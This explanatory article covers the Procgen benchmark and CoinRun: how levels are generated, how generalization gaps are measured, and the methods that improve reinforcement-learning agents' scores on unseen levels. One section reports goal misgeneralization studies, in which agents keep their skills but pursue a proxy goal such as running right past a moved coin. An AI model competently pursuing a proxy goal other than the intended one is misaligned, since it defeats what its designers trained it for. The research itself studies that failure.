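# Procgen and CoinRun as testbeds for goal misgeneralization and for interpreting reinforcement-learning agents

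## Agents, rewards and two ways to fail in a new level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. It is one of sixteen such games in the Procgen Benchmark. OpenAI built both to measure how well artificial agents handle situations they have not seen before. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) described CoinRun, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) described the full suite.

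AI safety researchers later used the games in two other ways. They moved the reward, which produced agents that still play with most of their old skill but head for the wrong place. They also studied the agents' small neural networks to find out what the networks detect and what determines their actions. The games suit both purposes because an experimenter can move one object in a level, leave everything else alone and see what changes.

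### How an agent plays and learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game returns the next observation and a number, the reward. In Procgen the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and there are 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. One run through a level is an episode. In CoinRun the agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin, not for running, jumping or dodging. Reaching the coin is therefore the intended goal, meaning the goal that the training reward is given for.

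In the standard game, the coin lies at the far right of every level. An agent trained only on such levels has two parts. The policy, or actor, turns the current image into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. In front of a saw, for instance, a good policy puts most of the probability on jumping. The value function, or critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, giving less weight to distant reward. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a discount of 0.999 per timestep for their CoinRun agent, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% of a coin at hand, and a coin 500 steps away for about 61%. Since the coin is the only reward, they could read the value function as a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. The value estimate is used for training and has no direct part in choosing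 actions, so the actor and the critic can diverge.

The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced at OpenAI by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm then compares the outcome of each action with the value function's prediction. It makes actions that went better than predicted more probable and those that went worse less probable, and corrects the value function's predictions. PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on the size of each change. Once an action's probability has shifted by a set fraction in the favoured direction, typically 20%, shifting it further no longer improves the training objective, so the algorithm can safely reuse the same batch of play several times. On seven simulated robotics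 tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, although a single task accounts for the negative figure. In the standard Procgen set-up, 256 copies of a game run for 256 steps each before an update, so a full training run of 200 million steps contains about 3,000 rounds of playing and updating.

Reward affects the agent only through these corrections. It does not appear in the image, and once training stops, the agent keeps playing with whatever habits the corrections produced.

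### The network behind the policy

In most Procgen agents, one neural network outputs both the policy and the value function. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and training adjusts the constants in them, which are called weights. The operations are arranged in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A convolutional layer does this with small filters, commonly 3 by 3 positions. It slides each filter across the image and computes one number at every position, which is large where the local pattern fits the filter and small where it does not. The grid of numbers from each filter is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, so they can respond to whole objects as well as patches of colour.

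A single channel in a neural network can be easy to interpret. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. In one of these channels, the positive activations are at the cheese's location, and they move when the cheese is moved.

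Most Procgen agents share a network design from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). IMPALA was a system for training agents on many machines at once, but Procgen researchers generally keep only its network and train with PPO instead. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) still treats the network and PPO as the standard for the benchmark, and it describes the network's structure. The image passes through three main blocks. Each begins with a convolutional layer, then halves the height and width of the grids by keeping only the largest activation in each neighbourhood (max-pooling), and ends with two residual blocks. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to their input, so that information can also pass through unchanged. Each main block therefore has five convolutional layers, for fifteen in all, with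 16 channels in the first main block and 32 in the other two.

By the end, the 64 by 64 image has shrunk to 32 grids of 8 by 8. The network joins these 2,048 numbers into one list, reduces it to 256 numbers, and uses those to compute both the action probabilities and the value estimate. The large version that Espeholt and colleagues used had 1.6 million weights and a memory component. Procgen agents usually have no memory component, so a coin that has scrolled off the screen no longer affects what the agent does. The depth seems to be needed, because a simpler convolutional network that Cobbe and colleagues tried on the sixteen games almost completely failed to learn.

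### New levels of the same kind, and levels of another kind

An agent overfits when it learns the particulars of its training levels instead of a skill that carries over to other levels. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average and training ran for 256 million steps. An agent with only 100 training levels therefore plays each one about 25,000 times, which gives it ample opportunity to overfit.

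The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's score on its training levels and its score on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the IMPALA network on 100 CoinRun levels. The agents completed 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of new ones, a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 16,000 training levels, agents completed 98.0% of the training levels and 97.8% of new ones, a gap of 0.2 points.

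The test cannot establish that the second group of agents had learned to fetch the coin, because the coin lay at the far right of every unseen level. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that simply heads right would both have scored close to 98%. The unseen levels came from the same generator with the same settings as the training levels, which is why the gap is a clean measure of overfitting.

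To separate them, an experimenter has to change the kind of level, which is called a distribution shift. For the CoinRun agent the change can be very small. The saws, enemies and chasms stay as they were, but the coin may lie anywhere the character can reach. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards, and that which one training produces depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the random initial weights. Adding levels of the old kind does not remove the ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who ran the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent on 100,000 levels, several times the number needed to close the ordinary generalization gap, and it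 still generally ran past the coin once the coin had moved.

### Two ways to miss the coin

Suppose the coin lies on a raised platform halfway along the level. The agent may climb up and take it, as its designers intended. Or it may fall into a chasm, run into a saw or press against a crate until time runs out, reaching neither the coin nor the end. The second outcome is a capability failure, in which the agent's skill breaks down, perhaps because a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupts the network's responses to nearby objects.

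In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent times its jumps, dodges the enemies, passes under the platform and reaches the wall on the far right, just as it did in training. It can still move through levels, but that skill no longer leads it to the coin. Moving right is a proxy goal here, one that earned similar reward to the intended goal throughout training but does not in this level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels in which following the proxy can reduce reward. The level with the raised platform is one, but levels with the coin against the right-hand wall are not.

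Both failures earn zero, so an observer can't tell them apart by score. The observer has to look at where the agent goes across many levels, because a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, and one that heads for the coin can die on the way.

Langosco and colleagues argue that the type of failure matters even when both lose the same amount of reward, because an agent that has lost its skill can do harm only by accident, whereas one that keeps its skill can use it to reach arbitrarily bad situations. CoinRun can't demonstrate this difference because it has no negative rewards. Shah and colleagues give an example that does, from a three-dimensional game in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres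 in the wrong order, it followed competently and repeatedly lost points, ending well below what it would usually have earned by standing still.

### What "goal" means here

An agent can have a goal, in the sense used here, without having a plan or an intention. Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with an agent's behaviour if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well, and they state that the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. They draw on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Langosco and colleagues note that a network might in principle learn to run its own search for actions that serve some objective, but that goal misgeneralization can occur without such a search. They do not claim to have found one in their agents.

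The same behaviour can fit several goals. An agent that always finishes at the right-hand end of the level might be moving right, or moving towards a tall wall that faces left. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on ordinary levels, so telling them apart requires testing the agent on another altered level.

Describing a CoinRun agent as having a goal helps predict where it will end up in levels with different layouts. A list of key presses could not do this, because each level requires a different sequence of jumps. The word "goal" may still overstate what could be just a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal is a separate question, which researchers can settle only by examining the activations.

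### The main steps, 2018 to 2025

- 2018: OpenAI releases CoinRun.
- 2019: OpenAI releases the other fifteen games together with a revised CoinRun, in a post of 3 December, OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019).
- 2020: Hilton and colleagues publish their study of what a CoinRun agent's network detects in the image.
- 2021: Langosco and colleagues circulate the first goal misgeneralization experiments under the name "objective robustness failure". They take over the present term from Shah and colleagues for the 2022 version.
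- 2023: Mini and colleagues examine one of the maze-solving networks from those experiments and steer it by changing its activations.
- 2025: Abdel Sadek and colleagues test whether it helps to choose training levels by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would.

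## How CoinRun generates levels and measures overfitting

Until about 2018, most reinforcement-learning researchers tested their agents on the same games and levels they used to train them. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) called this training on the test set. A high score under those conditions may come from either skill or memorizing the levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on a single level of a Zelda-style game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored lower than a random policy on other levels.

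Nichol and colleagues built a benchmark from 58 levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, using 47 for training and holding out 11 for testing. The test levels mostly had the same objects and textures as the training levels, in new layouts. An agent could practise on each test level for a million timesteps, and its score was averaged over that practice. PPO scored 1,489 when it started from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the 47 levels. Human players averaged 7,438 after two hours with the training levels. A script that replayed its most rewarding button sequences, without using the screen input, beat PPO from scratch with a score of 1,904. OpenAI then ran a public contest on new Sonic levels, and the best of 229 competing teams scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018).

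With so few levels, an agent can do well in training by relying on cues that have little to do with the game. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) mapped which parts of the image influenced an agent playing Sonic and found that it relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. These change in step with the character's progress through a familiar level, so the agent can use them to choose which button to press next. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target score in training. Covering the scoreboard and timer during training raised scores on new levels by about 10%, from 1,130 to 1,250 for agents with the IMPALA network.

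The shortage of levels also made progress hard to measure, as Cobbe and colleagues later noted. CoinRun removed the shortage by generating levels automatically.

### From a seed to a level

CoinRun's generator accepts about 4.3 billion seeds and always builds the same level from the same seed. It first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty then affects how many sections the level has, how long and how high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues found that this mixture gives agents a useful curriculum, because an agent early in training that dies in every hard level still reaches the coin in some easy ones and so has some reward to learn from.

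The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles, which kill the character on contact. Collecting the coin gives a fixed reward, the only reward in the game. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps, depending on the level.

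Cobbe and colleagues deliberately made CoinRun simpler than Sonic. Existing algorithms learn to play it almost perfectly given enough levels and training, so a low score on new levels points to poor generalization rather than to the game being too hard.

The agent's image is centred on the character and covers only part of the level. In a long level, the agent has to travel right for some time before it can see the coin. A single image doesn't show the character's speed, which the agent needs to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues supplied it by painting two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity. They also tried showing the agent several recent images at once, and giving the network a memory. Both worked, but agents learned faster and generalized better with the painted squares. The later Procgen version of CoinRun leaves the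 squares out by default.

### Nine training sets

For the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained one agent on each of eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps, and every episode used a level drawn at random from its training set. The agent with the unlimited supply played about two million levels, almost never the same one twice. The team ran the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

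They then fixed the agents' weights and measured how often each agent reached the coin, over 10,000 episodes per result. Unlike the Sonic agents, these agents did not train on the new levels. They compared the IMPALA network with Nature-CNN, an older network with three convolutional layers often used for Atari games. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for five of the nine set sizes, averaged over the five runs.

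| Training levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 99.45 | 66.79 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 97.85 | 70.54 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 90.18 | 78.35 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 89.24 | 87.58 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | 90.87 | 90.04 |

With 100 training levels, the two networks do equally badly on new levels. With 500, the IMPALA network is almost 10 points ahead, and with 4,000 it is more than 17 points ahead. Its advantage therefore depends on having enough variety in the training levels.

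The generalization gap can also be misleading on its own. With 16,000 training levels, Nature-CNN's gap shrinks to less than two percentage points, partly because the network does worse on its training levels than when it trains on fewer, and it still fails about one in eight new levels.

In the code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released, training covers all three difficulties, but the test command draws only high-difficulty levels, as the team did in the first version of the paper. If someone repeats the experiment with this command, a drop in score reflects harder levels as well as unfamiliar ones. The difference in difficulty can't explain the gaps in the table, because agents with unlimited training levels score about the same in both columns.

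### What helped on 500 levels

Cobbe and colleagues proposed a fixed set of 500 levels as a benchmark because agents overfit to it strongly and any improvement is easy to see. They preferred this to comparing how fast agents learn from unlimited levels, because well-chosen training settings can speed up learning without improving generalization.

The team improved scores on new levels by extending the IMPALA network from three blocks to five and doubling the number of channels in each layer. Enlarging it further brought diminishing returns and much longer training times. Size isn't the only thing that matters, though. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed for recognizing photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. Training scores barely predicted which networks would generalize. All 16 scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the training levels, but their scores on new levels ranged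 from 2.5 to 6.5. Two versions of VGG, a large image-recognition network, scored only 3 on new levels.

The other remedies that Cobbe and colleagues tried are forms of regularization, which means changing the training process to discourage overfitting. Researchers had long used most of them for image recognition but rarely in reinforcement learning, where testing on the training levels hid the problem that they address. The team tried each one on the original IMPALA network:

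- An L2 penalty makes large weights costly, which favours simpler solutions. It noticeably reduced the generalization gap, and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 worked best.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. It helped less than the L2 penalty and worked best when it removed 10% of activations.
- Data augmentation alters the training images. The team used a version of a method named Cutout, covering parts of each image with rectangles of random sizes and colours, and scores on new levels rose significantly.
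- Batch normalization rescales the activations in each layer using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. It also gave a significant improvement.
- Added randomness makes the agent act less predictably. In one version the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, the training objective gave the agent a larger bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. Each version improved generalization more than any of the other four methods.

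Agents with dropout or added randomness learned more slowly, so the team trained them for 512 million timesteps and the ordinary agent for 256 million, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. The extra time alone is unlikely to explain the benefit of randomness, because the ordinary agent started to overfit after about 200 million timesteps and would have done slightly better if training had stopped early.

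Agents trained with data augmentation, batch normalization and an L2 penalty together did only slightly better than agents trained with one of the three. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success combining added randomness with the other methods and could not explain why.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why dropout and similar methods work less well for agents than for image classifiers. An agent produces its own training data by playing, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of images. If dropout removes an important activation just as the character should jump, the character may die before the agent sees the rest of the level. The noise also makes the value function's predictions less reliable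 and disturbs PPO's comparison of an action's old and new probabilities.

Igl and colleagues' remedy is to turn the noise off while the agent plays and while the value function makes predictions. The policy update then combines a calculation made with noise and one made without it. They added a penalty on how much information the network keeps about each image, and beat the previous best results on CoinRun by a large margin.

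This is slightly at odds with the success of random actions in the earlier experiments, since random actions can also kill the character. But they lead it into situations it would not otherwise encounter, and in CoinRun that benefit may outweigh the extra deaths.

### CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes

Cobbe and colleagues built two more games to check whether overfitting also occurred outside CoinRun. Both require the agent to remember where it has been, so they added a memory component, an LSTM, to the IMPALA network.

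CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels, with several coins scattered at random across platforms and monsters moving among them. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives another 9. The agent has 1,000 timesteps and sometimes has to backtrack. Agents did not reach their best possible play even after two billion timesteps of training. With 100 training levels, agents averaged a total reward of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With about 400,000 levels, they averaged 15.2 on both.

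Between those two sizes, the training score falls to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rises to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In image recognition, by contrast, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because the network has more examples to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the curriculum that a varied set of levels provides. When the set is large enough, the skills agents learn in some levels also help them in others, including other training levels. The same team later found this pattern in many of the sixteen Procgen games.

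In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 timesteps to reach a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and it sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 87% of new ones. They needed 64,000 mazes to reach 98%, which CoinRun agents had reached with 16,000 levels. The team suspected that LSTMs might be poorly suited to generalizing in games of this kind, but left the question open.

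### The fixed position of the coin

The seed changes the terrain, obstacles and length of a CoinRun level, but the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues later varied its position. An agent can rely on the coin's fixed position much as the Sonic agents relied on the timer. The timer predicts the correct action only in levels the agent trained on, so an agent that relies on it does worse on new levels, and this appears as a generalization gap. Heading right works in every level that CoinRun's generator can produce, so the gap cannot reveal an agent that relies on it.

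The Sonic benchmark rewarded agents directly for moving right, and CoinRun's fixed coin rewards much the same behaviour. CoinRun-Platforms scatters coins across the level, so an agent that only moved right would miss many of them. The fixed coin did not undermine the original experiment, in which Cobbe and colleagues tested whether agents could complete levels they had never seen.

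## The sixteen Procgen games and their use in mainstream research

A method that helps agents in CoinRun may help only in platform games. To test methods more widely, OpenAI built fifteen more games and released them with a revised CoinRun as the Procgen Benchmark. Until then, researchers had mostly compared agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to match its variety but avoid its main weakness, which is that an agent meets nearly the same situations in every episode.

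All sixteen games use the same image size and the same 15 actions, so the same network and training code work for each. Each level's seed determines its layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. A game runs at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, including the time to draw the images. Each game has an easy and a hard setting, and training on easy takes about an eighth of the computing power needed for hard. Individual levels vary widely in difficulty within each setting.

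### The games

Later safety research relies mainly on CoinRun, Maze and Heist. CoinRun's obstacles are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The Procgen version is significantly harder than the original because it leaves out the painted squares that showed the character's speed.

In Maze, a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese, the only reward. The generator starts with every cell walled off, then uses Kruskal's algorithm to remove randomly chosen walls between cells that are not yet connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, and the agent sees the whole maze at once. The cheese can be anywhere, so an agent can't find it by always heading in the same direction, as it can find the coin in CoinRun.

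Heist also takes place in a maze. The agent has to steal a gem behind a network of locks in three colours. Each key opens the lock of the same colour, and the keys the agent holds appear in the top right corner of the image. Only the gem earns a reward, so the agent has to learn to collect keys and open locks without being directly rewarded for either.

The other thirteen games are variations on familiar arcade games. Ninja, Jumper and Climber are platform games. StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder, CaveFlyer and Dodgeball involve shooting or throwing. The player collects orbs while avoiding enemies in Chaser, digs for diamonds in Miner, crosses roads and rivers in Leaper, eats smaller fish in BigFish, and gathers fruit while avoiding other objects in FruitBot.

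### The standard test and its scores

The standard test trains an agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps on the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps on easy. The agent then plays levels from the full distribution, nearly all of them new to it. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize at roughly that number. The protocol is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the easy version and excludes the 200 training levels from the test.

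The games pay very different amounts, so researchers convert each score to a normalized return before averaging:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average reward per episode. R_min is the average reward a policy can get when trained without seeing the image. R_max is the highest possible reward in most games and an estimate in the others. For example, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports an average reward of 5.93 for agents on unseen levels of Miner. On the easy setting, Miner has an R_min of 1.5 and an R_max of 13, so the normalized return is (5.93 − 1.5) / (13 − 1.5), or about 0.39.

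In CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so an agent can reach the coin in about half of the levels without seeing anything, presumably by running right and jumping. Random play scores lower, at 3.28 in Keshari's measurement, which normalizes to −0.34. A normalized return of zero therefore reflects some learning, though none that depends on seeing the coin.

### What the first experiments found

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents in every game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfit strongly to small sets in almost all games and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

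Another experiment imitated the usual way of training agents on Atari games. Each episode started at the same first level, and the agent moved through a fixed sequence of levels until it failed one, which ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the team then put the levels in a random order, the agents' scores collapsed. The training scores had not shown that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

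Variety among levels can also make a game learnable. In each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the team chose one hard level and trained PPO only on that level. The agents had earned no reward after 200 million steps, because an untrained agent almost never reaches the reward in such a level. Training on a mixed set of levels avoids this problem, as it did in the original CoinRun.

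Larger networks learned faster and generalized better. The team doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of the IMPALA network, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The gains were fairly consistent, though larger in some games than in others.

The team also compared PPO with Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and learns from a large store of past play. With default settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. Averaging its updates over eight parallel copies improved its results greatly, and it then clearly beat PPO in several games. But PPO was much more consistent across the sixteen games, and most later work on Procgen used it as a starting point.

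### Altering images without misleading PPO

Covering parts of the training images had already improved scores in CoinRun, but Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that altering images can also disrupt PPO. To limit the size of an update, PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one, and this ratio should be 1 before any update. But if the old probability comes from the original image and the new one from an altered copy, the ratio may be far from 1 even though the policy has not changed, and PPO then treats the difference as a policy change.

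Their method, DrAC, uses only the original images in the PPO calculation, which keeps PPO's probability ratio correct. It then adds two penalties that train the network to ignore the alteration. One grows with the difference between the action probabilities for the original and altered images, and the other is the squared difference between the two value estimates.

The best alteration differs from game to game. A mirror image, for instance, swaps the effects of left and right. The full method, UCB-DrAC, therefore chooses among eight alterations, including cropping, rotation and colour changes, as training proceeds. Before each update, it favours alterations that were recently followed by high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely used.

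On unseen levels, UCB-DrAC averaged 139.7% of PPO's score. Choosing alterations at random gave 103.4%, and choosing them well but without the penalties gave 125.9%, so both parts of the method matter. The median across games was lower, at 118.5%, because a few games with large improvements raised the average.

### Separating the policy from the value function

Other researchers traced part of the overfitting to the network's two outputs, the policy and the value function, which usually share almost all of their layers. Sharing layers helps the policy, because the network learns to recognize useful features as it learns to predict reward. In Procgen, agents with two entirely separate networks learn much worse. But when layers are shared, a change that improves one output may harm the other.

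Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, kept the benefit of sharing while reducing the interference. Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases:

- In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy and the value function in separate networks.
- In the auxiliary phase, the policy network also learns to predict reward through an extra output. A penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began. The extra output serves only to improve the layers that the policy uses.

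The separation also lets the algorithm reuse data differently for the policy and the value function. One pass over each batch of play was nearly always enough for the policy, whereas value training kept improving up to about six passes in the auxiliary phase. PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned version of PPO in nearly every game. That experiment measured learning speed with an unlimited supply of levels, not generalization from a small set.

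*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identifies a direct way that sharing features between the policy and value function harms generalization. It compares two Ninja levels that begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs but have different backgrounds. The right action is the same in both, but one level takes 24 steps to finish and the other takes 50. Later rewards are discounted more, so the correct value estimates differ. An agent cannot infer a level's length from the opening layout, but it can recognize a training level by its background. A shared network can therefore improve its value estimates by memorizing backgrounds, and the policy inherits those features. The Sonic agents that relied on the on-screen timer had a similar problem, but here the value function creates the incentive.

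Raileanu and Fergus tested this explanation by training PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels. With more levels, agents scored better on unseen levels but predicted reward less accurately, as one would expect if accurate predictions depend on memorizing levels.

Their first algorithm, DAAC, uses two networks. The policy network learns to predict the advantage rather than total reward. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and it depends less on how much of the level remains. The second algorithm, IDAAC, adds a small network that takes the policy's features from two moments in an episode and predicts which came first. The policy network trains to make the order unpredictable, which discourages it from encoding progress through the level.

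Raileanu and Fergus compared these methods on the easy setting, with ten runs each. The table gives average scores as a percentage of PPO's. It includes prioritized level replay, which chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Prioritized level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
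| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG does best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC do better on unseen ones, which supports the explanation. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is well within the variation between runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from separating the networks and predicting the advantage.

### The 2020 competition

A method tuned on the sixteen public games may work only on those games. A 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference guarded against this with four new games that the entrants never saw. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Entrants submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organizers ran it. Each agent had 8 million steps to learn a game, far fewer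 than in the standard test. In the generalization track, agents also had only 200 training levels.

The competition attracted 545 participants and 4,805 submissions. The ten best teams advanced to a final on all twenty games. Team TRI won both tracks. On the generalization track, its normalized return was 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the organizers' PPO baseline. On the track with unlimited training levels, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.37 for the baseline. TRI used PPG and randomly shifted the images during the auxiliary phase.

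MSRL, the team that came second for generalization, scored 0.53 with ordinary PPO. It only added an L2 penalty on large weights and tuned the training settings and network size. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, all of which had helped in the original CoinRun experiments. Careful tuning alone can more than double PPO's score, which complicates any comparison that expresses scores as a percentage of PPO's.

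### Later results

By 2024, researchers had made further gains with different kinds of agent. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the Dreamer algorithm, which learns a model of the game and uses it to train the policy, averaged 66.0 on a normalized scale of 0 to 100 after 50 million steps, compared with 64.9 for PPG and 42.8 for PPO. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024), Jesson and Jiang modified VSOP, an algorithm that explores more deliberately than PPO. They showed the agent its last 16 images instead of one, used filters that extend across time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. The mean normalized return on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. A smaller version of these changes did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games. They suspect that PPO collects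 too little new information for a larger network to use.

One of the largest recent improvements again concerns the value function. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that a single value estimate for similar-looking moments in different levels misleads the policy. In their simplified example game, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in another. The first action is best in both. If the agent tries all three equally often, the average reward is 0.9 in the first level and 0.2 in the second. A value function that can't distinguish the levels predicts 0.55 for both.

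As in PPO, an action becomes more probable when it earns more than predicted. In the first level, even the worst action beats the shared prediction of 0.55, so trying it makes it more probable. In the second level, even the best action falls short, so trying it makes it less probable. With separate predictions of 0.9 and 0.2, the best action beats the prediction in both levels and the worst one does not. Liu and colleagues prove that in this simplified game the agent eventually settles on the best action with either shared or separate predictions, but a shared prediction repeatedly moves it away from that action first.

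Their remedy is to give the value function, but not the policy, the identity of the current training level. The policy can still play new levels because it never needs this information. Across all sixteen games, the better of two versions raised the normalized return on 600 unseen levels per game by 40.8% over an otherwise similar agent with a shared value function. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's explanation, since a value function that receives the level's number has less need to memorize the level's background. The 40.8% is not directly comparable with IDAAC's lead over PPO, because the two experiments use different baselines and averaging methods.

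Other recent work changes the policy network itself. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tests networks that learn to ignore parts of their input. These networks beat similar ones without this restriction in most games, but matched them in CoinRun, FruitBot and Leaper. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler policies. With 500 hard training levels, the penalty raised scores on unseen levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper.

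### Scores no better than chance

A small generalization gap is not always a good sign. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that plays at random on both training and unseen levels has a gap of zero. Keshari therefore compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels in eight games, using the easy setting and 200 training levels.

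In Heist, agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random play averaged 3.15. In a somewhat different set-up, agents trained for 25 million steps reached 6.94 on their training levels but only 3.00 on unseen ones, where their training had no measurable benefit. Such agents would be of little use for demonstrating goal misgeneralization, which requires skills that carry over to new levels.

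Scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. In Miner, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, as Procgen agents normally do, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play averaged 1.17. The score may drop because an agent without randomness can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. One team in the 2020 competition had this problem when its agent got stuck in one place. Keshari checked the code of eleven earlier projects that test on unseen levels and found that all of them sample actions when testing PPO and similar algorithms, but nine never set this explicitly in their test code.

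### One generator for training and testing

The standard test is limited mainly by how its levels are generated. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments for testing generalization and criticized those, including Procgen, in which researchers control only the seed. A new seed changes many features of a level at once, always within the same range as in training. Researchers can vary only the number of training levels. To test how an agent responds to one specific change, they have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart.

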